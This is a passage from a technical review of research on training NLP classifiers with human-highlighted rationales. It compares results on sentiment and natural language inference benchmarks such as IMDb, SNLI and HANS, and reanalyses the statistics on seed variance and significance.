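Human highlights can also guide changes to the training texts. *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces words that people did not highlight and keeps the label, instead of using an explanation loss. If the highlights contain the reasons for the label, the replacements should not change the correct label, and a model trained on the edited texts should learn to rely less on the words that vary.

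They sampled 50 labelled IMDb reviews and made seven new versions of each, using RoBERTa to replace 5% of the words that weren't highlighted. Then they trained RoBERTa-base on the resulting 400 texts, and repeated the procedure with ten different samples. As a control, they made the same number of new texts by replacing any words, highlighted or not.

A second method started with 100 reviews. An attribution method listed the phrases that most affected the model's predictions, and people checked the list. If the model relied on an irrelevant phrase, the researchers replaced it and kept the label. In one positive review, the film title "Soylent Green" became "Gang Orange". If the model had missed a good reason, they added the sentence containing it as a new training example. The table shows accuracy in percent. SemEval consists of tweets.

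| Training texts | IMDb | SemEval | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.60 | 77.28 | 79.29 | 91.53 | 89.63 |
| 50 reviews and 350 edits of any words | 89.65 | 79.20 | 78.89 | 91.93 | 89.73 |
| 50 reviews and 350 edits of unmarked words | 90.16 | 80.54 | 81.26 | 93.03 | 90.09 |
| 100 reviews and 700 corrections | 90.84 | 80.32 | 82.40 | 93.19 | 90.51 |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.23 | 71.17 | 80.23 | 93.66 | 90.29 |
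| 1,707 reviews and 1,707 counterfactual revisions | 92.70 | 69.98 | 80.30 | 91.87 | 90.48 |

Editing only unmarked words gave higher accuracy than editing any words on all five datasets, but much of the improvement did not depend on the highlights. On IMDb, for example, editing any words raised accuracy by 1.05 points, compared with 1.56 for editing only unmarked words. If the ten runs of each method are treated as independent, even the clearest of the five differences, 1.1 points on Yelp, is only about 1.5 standard errors. Including edits of any words as a control is still a strength of the study, because it separates the effect of the highlights from the benefit of more varied training text.

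These test sets contain ordinary reviews and tweets, unlike the edited training examples, so a model could not do well on them by learning patterns specific to the program's replacements. For the same reason, they do not test whether the model changes its prediction when the sentiment changes. Lu and colleagues evaluated on the 488 IMDb reviews that already had both counterfactual revisions and contrast sets, but they reported accuracy only on the original reviews.

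Lu and colleagues did measure how strongly the model responds to highlighted and unmarked words in the IMDb test reviews. The share of its sensitivity that fell on highlighted words rose from 42.8% with the 50 original reviews to 56.7% with the second method. Sensitivity here is the change in prediction when words are removed, which is closer to reliance than attention weights are. But they had used the same measure to find the phrases they corrected, so the increase partly confirms that training changed what they meant it to change. Scores on the existing contrast sets would have been a more independent check.

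## Does training on highlighted words weaken the shortcuts HANS exposes?

Training on human rationales has had at most a small effect on HANS scores. In the largest experiment it raised BERT's accuracy from 56.83% to 58.42%, on a test where answering "entailment" every time scores 50%. The researchers published only this overall score, which does not show whether any of the three shortcuts became weaker.

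### Supervising BERT's attention

*Natural Language Inference with a Human Touch* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) first described this experiment, and its final version added HANS to the tests. Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on about 550,000 SNLI pairs and used the explanation loss to supervise the last layer's attention from the classification token.

They first supervised each of that layer's 12 heads separately and ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy. Then they compared supervising the top 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 heads, using five seeds for each, and found that supervising the top three worked best. They suggest that heads have different functions, so pushing them all in the same direction can do harm. They made these choices using SNLI validation data, so the method was not tuned to HANS.

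The training target averaged the highlighted words with the words from the written explanations. For neutral pairs with highlights only in the hypothesis, the researchers used only the explanation words, so that the target could cover both sentences. Accuracy on the SNLI validation data was 89.89% without supervision, 90.41% with highlights, 90.35% with explanation words and 90.46% with both. The HANS result therefore applies to the combination, although highlights alone did almost as well on SNLI.

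The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over 25 seeds per method. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis. The last column is the gain divided by the ordinary model's error rate.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Supervised BERT | Change | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI validation | 90.05 | 90.45 | +0.40 | 4.0% |
| SNLI test | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 | 3.9% |
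| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 | 3.8% |
| MNLI, mismatched genres | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 | 3.1% |
| MNLI, matched genres | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 | 3.3% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 | −0.6% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 | 3.7% |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI were significant at the 0.1% level after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of test sets, in this case seven. The HANS gain was significant at the 5% level before the correction but not after it. On ANLI, both models did slightly worse than guessing at random among three labels.

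The gain in points was largest on HANS, but BERT also started with far more errors there than on SNLI or MNLI. Supervision removed between 3% and 4% of the errors on every test set except ANLI. This would be expected if supervision made BERT slightly better at inference in general, without affecting the HANS shortcuts in particular. The share of errors removed was no larger on SNLI-hard than on the full SNLI test set, although Stacey and colleagues conclude that human explanations help most with the hardest SNLI pairs.

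They also added a new attention layer on top of BERT and supervised that instead. The layer gives each token a weight and bases the prediction on the weighted average of the token vectors, so its weights affect the prediction more directly than those of three of twelve attention heads. This model scored 1.02 points higher than ordinary BERT on HANS, not a significant difference. It also gained less than the model with supervised heads on SNLI-hard and both parts of MNLI.

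The benefit on SNLI was smaller for DeBERTa, a more accurate successor to BERT. Supervision raised its test accuracy from 92.59% to 92.69%, removing about 1.3% of the errors, compared with 3.9% for BERT.

### More attention to the premise

In the last layer of ordinary BERT, only 22.86% of the attention from the classification token went to the premise and the separator token after it. When Stacey and colleagues supervised all 12 heads, this share rose to 50.89%. It also rose from 31.1% to 54.2% in the layer below, which the explanation loss did not target. Supervising only three heads raised the lower layer's share to 54.8%.

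Stacey and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain the gain on SNLI-hard. A model that guesses from the hypothesis alone will do poorly on SNLI-hard, so paying more attention to the premise should help. But they did not test whether the shift caused the gain. One could check whether the supervised model changes its answer more often than the ordinary one when the premise is edited to change the label. The crowdworkers' revised premises would suit this test.

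The explanation is less convincing for HANS. A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic already reads the premise, since it has to check whether the premise contains the hypothesis's words. More attention to the premise could even make that check easier. To answer HANS examples correctly, the model also has to use word order and grammatical relations.

Human rationales provide little information about either. Consider the HANS premise "The senators mentioned the artist" and the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators". An annotator would probably highlight "senators", "mentioned" and "artist" in both sentences. The same highlights would suit a hypothesis that repeats the premise, where the label is entailment. The target attention would be the same in both cases, apart from the positions of the words, and wouldn't indicate who mentioned whom.

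Supervision also moved attention away from some of the words that express these relations. The table shows the percentage of the classification token's attention that went to different kinds of words, averaged over five seeds.

| Kind of word | Ordinary BERT | Three heads supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 28.1 | 43.5 |
| Verbs | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Adjectives | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Prepositions | 7.8 | 5.0 |
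| Auxiliary verbs | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Determiners | 14.3 | 6.0 |
| Punctuation | 14.2 | 7.7 |

In "The doctor was paid by the actor", the auxiliary "was" and the preposition "by" show that the actor did the paying. Auxiliaries and prepositions received less attention after supervision, while nouns and verbs, which make up most of the overlap in HANS, received more. This suggests that the highlights did not teach BERT to look for the cues that HANS requires, although the supervised model may still have used "was" and "by", because a model can use words that get little attention.

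### What 58% can mean

The overall HANS score is the average of six scores, one for each combination of heuristic and correct label, so many different changes could produce the same gain. A rise of 1.59 points corresponds to 477 more correct answers out of 30,000. A model could achieve this with an improvement of about 48 points on one of the 30 subcases and no change on the others.

The first row below uses the average scores from McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuning runs of BERT as a realistic starting point. Those models were trained on MNLI, but their average overall score of about 56.7% is close to the 56.83% scored by the ordinary BERT trained on SNLI. The other rows are invented examples of how the overall score could rise by about 1.6 points. All figures are percentages.

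| Model | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 ordinary runs | 98 | 28 | 5 | 13 | 56.7 |
| Only the overlap shortcut weakens | 98 | 38 | 5 | 13 | 58.3 |
| All three shortcuts weaken slightly | 98 | 31 | 8 | 17 | 58.3 |
| The model answers "entailment" less often | 88 | 41 | 18 | 27 | 58.3 |

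In the last example, the model gains more than 13 points on non-entailed pairs but loses 10 on entailed ones. The published score of 58.42% fits all three examples.

The shortcuts would remain strong even on the most favourable reading. If accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 98%, an overall score of 58.42% would imply about 19% accuracy on non-entailed pairs, so the supervised model would still wrongly answer "entailment" on about four out of five of them.

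### How many seeds does a gain of 1.6 points need?

McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On average, two of the resulting models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. On non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

Most of that variation came from four of the five subcases:

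| Non-entailed overlap pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training on MNLI can reach many equally good solutions, some of which use sentence structure more than others, and that the seed determines which one a run finds. However, every run failed on passives.

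Moving from the worst to the best run on non-entailed overlap pairs would raise the overall HANS score by 50/6, or about 8 points, if nothing else changed, which is about five times the gain from rationale supervision. An average gain of 1.59 points over 25 runs could mean that every run improved slightly, or that about five runs switched to a much better solution and the others stayed the same. The second is plausible because the 100 models described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* fall into separate groups in the space of possible weights. Publishing the 25 individual scores would help show which happened.

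The number of seeds needed depends on how much the overall score varies. McCoy and colleagues give standard deviations of 12, 2 and 4 points for the three non-entailed categories, and 1, 0 and 1 for the entailed ones. If the six categories varied independently, the standard deviation of the overall score would be

√(12² + 2² + 4² + 1² + 0² + 1²) / 6 = 2.1 points.

If instead the non-entailed categories rose and fell together, it would be about (12 + 2 + 4) / 6 = 3.0 points. The approximate number of seeds per method is then

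*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²,

where *s* is this standard deviation and *d* is the true difference between the methods. The value 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of reaching it. With a correction for seven test sets, 1.96 becomes 2.69.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, provide a lower estimate of the variation. They trained each of several models ten times and found a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst HANS scores. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is typically about three standard deviations, which suggests a value of about 1.3 points. For a true difference of 1.59 points, the three estimates give:

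| Standard deviation across seeds | Seeds per method | With correction for seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 11 | 17 |
| 2.1 points | 28 | 44 |
| 3.0 points | 56 | 89 |

In Stacey and colleagues' experiment, the gain of 1.59 points was significant before the correction but not after it. With 25 seeds per method and equal variation, the first result requires a standard deviation below about 2.8 points, and the second requires one above about 2.0. The standard deviation across their runs was therefore probably between 2.0 and 2.8 points, so the estimate of 2.1 fits their experiment best.

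With a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.4 to 2.8 points. Stacey and colleagues' 25 seeds were nearly enough for an uncorrected test, and far more than most researchers in this field use. With three seeds per method, as in ER-TEST, a method with a true gain of 1.59 points would appear worse than ordinary training about 18% of the time. Confirming the 1.02-point gain from the added attention layer would take about 67 seeds per method.

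#### Why 30,000 test pairs do not help

The overall HANS score varies more between seeds than expected for a test set of 30,000 pairs, because many pairs come from the same template and a model tends to get those right or wrong together. If a model's answers varied independently between seeds, the score would have a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√30,000, or 0.29 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is about seven times as large.

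Zhou and colleagues express this by splitting the variance of accuracy on *N* examples into two parts:

variance = (sum of the variances of single answers + sum of the covariances between answers) / *N*².

On HANS, most of the variance in the score comes from covariance between pairs. Adding more pairs from the same templates would therefore do little to stabilise the score, and a significance test that treats the pairs as independent would greatly overstate the evidence for a gain.

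A single model's HANS scores also fluctuated during training, while its MNLI and SNLI scores changed smoothly. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on the standard validation sets had correlations above 0.95 with each other during training, but much lower correlations with scores on many of the specialised tests. Stacey and colleagues chose attention heads and λ by accuracy on SNLI, which keeps HANS a fair test but may not find the settings that work best on it.

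### Methods that target the shortcuts

Researchers have achieved much larger gains with training examples on which the shortcuts fail. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used a program to swap the subject and object of MNLI sentences. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as non-entailed. They added 405 such pairs to MNLI's roughly 300,000 training examples and fine-tuned BERT with 15 seeds. They also list other researchers' method, which gives more weight to difficult training examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

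| Training | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 96 | 99 | 99 | 28 | 5 | 13 | 57 |
| MNLI and 405 swapped pairs | 77 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 25 | 23 | 63 |
| More weight on difficult examples | 77 | 91 | 93 | 82 | 41 | 61 | 74 |

The swapped pairs raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs by 43 points but the overall score by only six, because accuracy on entailed pairs fell and accuracy on the other two shortcuts changed much less. A small overall gain from rationale supervision could hide a similar improvement, but there is no evidence that it does.

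The added swapped sentences also improved BERT's performance on other kinds of sentence. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 33% to 77% for those with relative clauses, and from 41% to 81% for those with prepositional phrases. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents much of the relevant sentence structure but sees too few training examples in which that structure matters. Accuracy on passives rose only from 1% to 29%, and tripling the number of swapped pairs reduced it to 13%. As a control, the researchers added sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels, which did not improve on ordinary training.

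If Min and colleagues are right, their account helps explain why rationales helped so little. A swapped pair directly penalises a model that ignores word order, because the model gets the label wrong. Highlighting words in an SNLI pair doesn't change its label, and a model that relies on word overlap can usually get that label right while also attending to the highlighted words. The comparison is imperfect because Stacey and colleagues trained on SNLI, not MNLI. Still, a program generated the 405 swapped pairs, while people had to explain hundreds of thousands of SNLI pairs for a gain about a quarter as large.

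### A later test with no gain

In the later test by Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, HANS accuracy fell by about one point with rationale supervision. If their models varied between seeds as much as BERT does, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the decline would be compatible with a small gain, a small loss or no effect. *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) also used HANS, but with written explanations made from templates.

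Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's HANS scoring also has a problem. For the model without rationale supervision, they report an accuracy of 67.09% but a macro F1 of 28.57%. With two labels and equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, that accuracy requires a macro F1 of at least 63%. Averaging in an unused third label with a score of zero would still give at least 42%. They may have scored the labels differently or used an unbalanced selection of pairs, so their HANS accuracy may not be comparable with Stacey and colleagues' 58.42%.

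## Do the gains depend on the task and on which words people highlight?

Highlights have generally helped sentiment classifiers more than inference models, but no single property of the tasks or the highlights explains all the results. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison because it uses the same methods on both tasks.

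### The same methods on two tasks

Katakkar and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods. Classify-and-extract trains one network to predict the label and tag the words that people highlighted, but the network can still use the other words to predict the label. Extract-then-classify trains an extractor to select the words a person would highlight and a separate classifier to predict the label from those words alone.

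For sentiment, they trained BERT and ELECTRA, a similar pretrained encoder, on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues' annotators highlighted. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five seeds. "Revisions" are the crowdworkers' counterfactual revisions of IMDb reviews.

| Model and training | Same source | Revisions | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
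| BERT, labels only | 85.9 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 86.8 | 70.6 |
| BERT, classify-and-extract | 89.9 | 91.6 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| BERT, extract-then-classify | 90.4 | 87.5 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 68.6 |
| ELECTRA, labels only | 93.2 | 91.6 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| ELECTRA, classify-and-extract | 91.8 | 93.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 84.6 | 72.5 |
| ELECTRA, extract-then-classify | 93.1 | 91.5 | 77.2 | 84.2 | 94.7 | 66.7 |

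Katakkar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that highlights improve out-of-distribution accuracy while in-distribution accuracy stays about the same. This is true of ELECTRA, whose accuracy on Yelp rose by 15.7 points with extract-then-classify. But BERT's in-distribution accuracy also rose, by 4.0 and 4.5 points, and the 4.5-point gain is about 13 times its standard error. Some of BERT's out-of-distribution improvement may therefore come from being a better sentiment classifier in general.

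Extract-then-classify had the largest gains on Amazon and Yelp but none on the counterfactual revisions, where BERT's accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Classify-and-extract improved both models' accuracy on the revisions by about two points. So better accuracy on unfamiliar reviews is poor evidence that a model responds better to edits.

Highlighting a quarter of the training reviews worked about as well as highlighting all of them. BERT trained with classify-and-extract scored 85.3% on Amazon when a quarter were highlighted and 83.5% when all were. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the smaller share happened to balance the two parts of the loss better. They also report that highlighting a quarter improved both models by about six points on Amazon and Yelp, but their table shows BERT improving on Yelp only from 86.8% to 86.9%.

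For inference, they used 6,318 pairs from e-SNLI, all labelled entailment or contradiction. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Model and training | Same source | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 88.7 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| BERT, classify-and-extract | 89.8 | 66.6 | 80.5 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| BERT, extract-then-classify | 77.7 | 57.9 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 66.2 |
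| ELECTRA, labels only | 96.0 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| ELECTRA, classify-and-extract | 95.0 | 78.0 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| ELECTRA, extract-then-classify | 85.4 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 75.7 |

Katakkar and colleagues summarise these results as showing no visible gain, but highlights lowered ELECTRA's score on matched MNLI by 4.6 points, about 4.5 times the standard error. Classify-and-extract raised BERT's score by about 3.6 points on both sets of revised pairs, roughly twice the standard error, while BERT's MNLI scores fell slightly. Supervision may therefore have helped BERT with revised pairs, but it did not help ELECTRA, the better model.

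Katakkar and colleagues note that their results conflict with those of Stacey and colleagues, who found gains on MNLI by supervising attention. For BERT, the conflict may be only apparent. Stacey and colleagues' gains were below one point, and Katakkar and colleagues' experiment could not have detected a gain that small, because the difference between their BERT models on matched MNLI has a standard error of 1.4 points.

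### Do the highlighted words point to a label?

Katakkar and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how much a highlighted word reveals about the label on its own. "Amazing" usually indicates a positive review, but "sleeping" can be part of the reason for entailment in one pair and for contradiction in another. Annotators highlighted 21% of the distinct words at least once in the film reviews, compared with 80% in the inference data. If nearly every word is part of a reason somewhere, learning which words people highlight gives a model little information about the label.

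These percentages partly reflect how much of the text people highlighted. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports that highlights cover 11% of the words in these film reviews and 25% in e-SNLI. Even if people highlighted at random, a larger share of the e-SNLI vocabulary could end up highlighted.

Another result from Katakkar and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their explanation. For each word highlighted in the film reviews, they checked whether the label it usually appeared with was the same in other datasets. This was true of 65% of the shared words on Yelp but only 48% on Amazon, about what chance would give with two labels. Yet both models improved on Amazon with both methods. A stable link between individual words and labels therefore cannot fully explain the gains, although a count that treats every word equally may hide a few reliable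 ones.

In natural language inference, highlights may even strengthen a shortcut. Katakkar and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of words shared by the premise and hypothesis divided by the number of distinct words across both. The average was 0.25 for entailed pairs and 0.16 for contradictions. Among highlighted words alone, it was 0.30 and 0.09, so the gap more than doubled. A model that concentrates on highlighted words could therefore learn the lexical overlap heuristic.

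### Do highlighted words behave like causes?

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked whether the words people mark are like causes of the label. If they are, a model that relies on them should transfer well to new data. The researchers began with a linear regression in which a hidden factor *z* influences two features, but only the first feature affects the label *y*:

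*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁,  *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂,  *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃

The *u* terms are independent random variation. In a film review, *x*₁ could be the amount of praise and *x*₂ the genre. Classifiers trained on IMDb reviews treat "horror" as negative and "romance" as positive, although both words only name a genre.

If the regression observes praise exactly, it gives genre no weight, because genre adds no information about the label. If it observes praise with some error, genre becomes useful as a second, indirect measure of praise. Setting *a*, *b*, *c* and the variances of *z* and the *u* terms to 1 gives these weights:

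| Error variance, praise | Error variance, genre | Weight on praise | Weight on genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

More error in either the praise feature or the genre feature shifts weight to the other. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of words has a similar effect, even though the words themselves contain no measurement error.

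This is the causal version, in which the text determines the label an annotator chooses. In the anticausal version, the reviewer's opinion is the label and causes the words of praise. The regression then gives genre some weight even without measurement error, because praise is an imperfect sign of the opinion. Adding noise shifts the weights in the same directions as before, so both versions predict the same experimental results. Replacing marked words in the training texts with random words should reduce accuracy more on new kinds of data than on the original kind. Replacing unmarked words should reduce accuracy less on new data than on the original kind, or even improve it on new data.

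Kaushik and colleagues tested this first on sentiment, using two sets of IMDb reviews. The marked words were those that editors had changed to reverse the label in one set, and Zaidan and colleagues' highlights in the other. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all marked or all unmarked words in the training reviews. Longformer is a BERT-type model for long texts.

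| Classifier | Marked by | Marked replaced: IMDb | Marked replaced: Yelp | Unmarked replaced: IMDb | Unmarked replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | editors | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | editors | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Support vector machine | highlights | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer | highlights | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

All four rows fit the weaker form of the prediction. Replacing marked words always hurt accuracy more on Yelp than on IMDb, and replacing unmarked words always hurt it less. Accuracy on Yelp rose in only two cases. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used attention or gradients to choose the words, so the human marks contained information that these automatic methods missed.

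The inference experiments used BERT trained on e-SNLI pairs labelled entailment or contradiction. The last two columns below show how much of the model's accuracy above 50% was lost to the noise. Guessing would give 50% accuracy because the two labels are equally common.

| Test set | No noise | Marked replaced | Unmarked replaced | Share lost, marked | Share lost, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
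| Same source | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 47% | 15% |
| Revised premises | 72.7 | 51.4 | 70.4 | 94% | 10% |
| Revised hypotheses | 84.7 | 53.2 | 79.2 | 91% | 16% |
| MNLI, matched | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 | 87% | 19% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 91% | 18% |

The first half of the prediction holds clearly. Without the marked words, BERT still got 72% right on pairs from the same source but did little better than guessing on the other four sets. The unmarked words must therefore contain cues that help mainly within e-SNLI.

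Support for the second half is weaker. Replacing unmarked words lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on data from the same source and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other sets, which Kaushik and colleagues count as support. But the model had less accuracy to lose on the other sets. As a share of accuracy above guessing, only the loss on the revised premises was smaller than the loss on data from the same source.

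To vary the noise gradually, Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, while the average in e-SNLI is about five. Many of these pairs had more marked than unmarked words, so replacing all the marked words changed more of the text than replacing all the unmarked ones. This could explain why marked words mattered so much more overall, but not why the damage was greater on new data.

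So highlighted words matter for inference as well as for sentiment, and what a model learns from them transfers to other data, which makes the weak results of rationale supervision on inference more puzzling. The HANS results suggest that this may be because highlights show which words matter but not how they relate to each other. Kaushik and colleagues note that it is less clear how to train pretrained networks on highlights than on revised texts, which researchers can simply add to the training data.

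### When highlights leave out what a model needs

Carton, Rathore and Tan scored human rationales for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the same two properties that REFER trains. In their version a higher score is better for both, and *p* is the probability the model gives its original prediction:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(text without rationale))

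If *p* is 0.9 for the full text, 0.6 for the rationale and 0.3 for the rest, sufficiency is 0.7 and comprehensiveness is 0.6.

Both scores depend on the model as well as on the highlights. In one e-SNLI example, a man "sits" in the premise and is "laying" down in the hypothesis. Those two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but their sufficiency for the model was only 0.002. In another example, the highlights themselves were incomplete because the annotator left out the title of the album that the question was about. In five of six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are simpler and less accurate.

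Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the rationales and tracked how the scores fell. In film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly because several highlighted phrases expressed the same opinion. In e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness fell slowly. This suggests that the highlighted words depend on each other, so a single one is of little use inside or outside the rationale. In the swimming dog example, "sleeping" gives a reason for contradiction only together with "swims". These results give more direct support than the vocabulary counts to the view that sentiment often depends on single words and inference on relations between words.

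Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, used sufficiency to estimate how much a model could gain from highlights. They tested e-SNLI and two tasks with longer texts, MultiRC and FEVER. In MultiRC, a model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true, and in FEVER, it judges whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim. They first gave an ordinary BERT only the human rationale at test time. Then they trained models with an extractor that selects words and a predictor that uses them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

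| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, rationale only | Standard rationale loss | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Showing BERT only the rationales helped it on MultiRC, but it still answered wrongly with about a quarter of them. One question was whether Mandy likes making pictures of baseball, and the annotator hadn't highlighted the words in the passage saying that she likes making pictures of flowers. BERT would have correctly answered 27% of the cases with such insufficient rationales if it had seen the full text.

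Carton and colleagues explain in the version published in 2022 that the rationale-only test can underestimate or overestimate how useful rationales are. Text with most of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so rationales seem less useful than they are. Training on such text removes that problem, but the highlighting pattern can then reveal the label. After this training, BERT was almost perfect on e-SNLI rationales, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the different highlighting rules for each label. For example, an empty premise would be enough to identify a neutral pair.

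#### Which changes to the loss helped?

Leaving out highlighted words did more harm than including irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, human rationales remained better than the full text until about 40% of their words were removed, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. On FEVER and e-SNLI, an extractor would have to find more than 90% of the highlighted words to beat the full text. So a loss that treats both kinds of error equally is a poor choice.

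Carton and colleagues tried four changes:

| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise missed highlights more heavily | helped | helped | no clear effect |
| Select whole sentences | helped | no clear effect | not tested |
| Tag the selected words without hiding the others | helped | helped | hurt |
| Learn only from rationales that lead BERT to the right label | no clear effect | hurt | hurt |

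These effects come from a regression over 36 to 72 trained models per dataset. They are more reliable than the scores of the best versions, because the best of 72 models will score well partly by luck. The improvements over ordinary BERT were 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, and the last was not statistically significant.

Selecting good rationales was the least successful change, lowering accuracy on e-SNLI by about 3 points. Carton and colleagues suggest that it left too little training data, since the extractor also became worse at predicting the sufficient rationales. Tagging words lets the predictor see the whole text again, so higher accuracy no longer shows that it used the selected words. Carton and colleagues also tested on ordinary examples from the same datasets, so their results do not show how the changes would affect contrast consistency or HANS scores.

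### Which explanation fits the other results?

The three gains follow the same order as the benefit BERT got from rationales alone, so sufficiency might predict where supervision works. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) cites a survey that recommends avoiding rationales with low sufficiency. However, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found little support for using sufficiency to predict gains in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They supervised the last layer's attention in four small pretrained models on 14 versions of six datasets, with three seeds each. BERT's gains tended to be larger when rationales were more sufficient, but the correlation was not significant (*p* = 0.33), and the other models showed weak correlations or none.

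Supervision improved the average score in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The total, 27 of 56 cases, is about what one would expect if supervision had no effect. This count understates how consistent BERT's gains were across seeds. BERT's clearest gain was in recognising arguments about topics absent from training, where its F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. None of the other three models improved on the unfamiliar topics, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

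The film reviews produced larger gains than e-SNLI, even though Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, unlike the e-SNLI workers, did not have to mark everything. Incomplete highlighting therefore does not explain the difference between sentiment and inference. Redundancy could explain it, because an annotator can skip one criticism in a negative review and still leave the model plenty of evidence.

Disagreement between annotators is not necessarily harmful. The words that two students marked in film reviews for Zaidan and colleagues overlapped only partly, but their dataset still produced gains. On hate speech, Kamp and colleagues found that training on words highlighted by at least one annotator mostly worked better than training only on words highlighted by all of them. This fits the finding that missing words do more harm than extra ones.

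The best-supported explanation, that inference depends on relations between words, also leaves some results unexplained. Highlights helped on MultiRC, even though it requires a model to connect a question to a passage. Stacey and colleagues found small but statistically significant gains on MNLI, and ER-TEST reported much larger ones on the same unseen data, although its starting model was weak and had more room to improve.

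Text length could produce a similar pattern. A model trained only on labels has to find the evidence in a film review among hundreds of words, and highlights narrow that search considerably, whereas an e-SNLI pair has only about 20 words. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, highlights also helped more on the two datasets with passages of over 300 words than on e-SNLI. But ER-TEST trained its sentiment models on short SST reviews and still found gains on longer reviews, so highlights can help even when the training texts are short.

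## Do written explanations work better than highlighted words?

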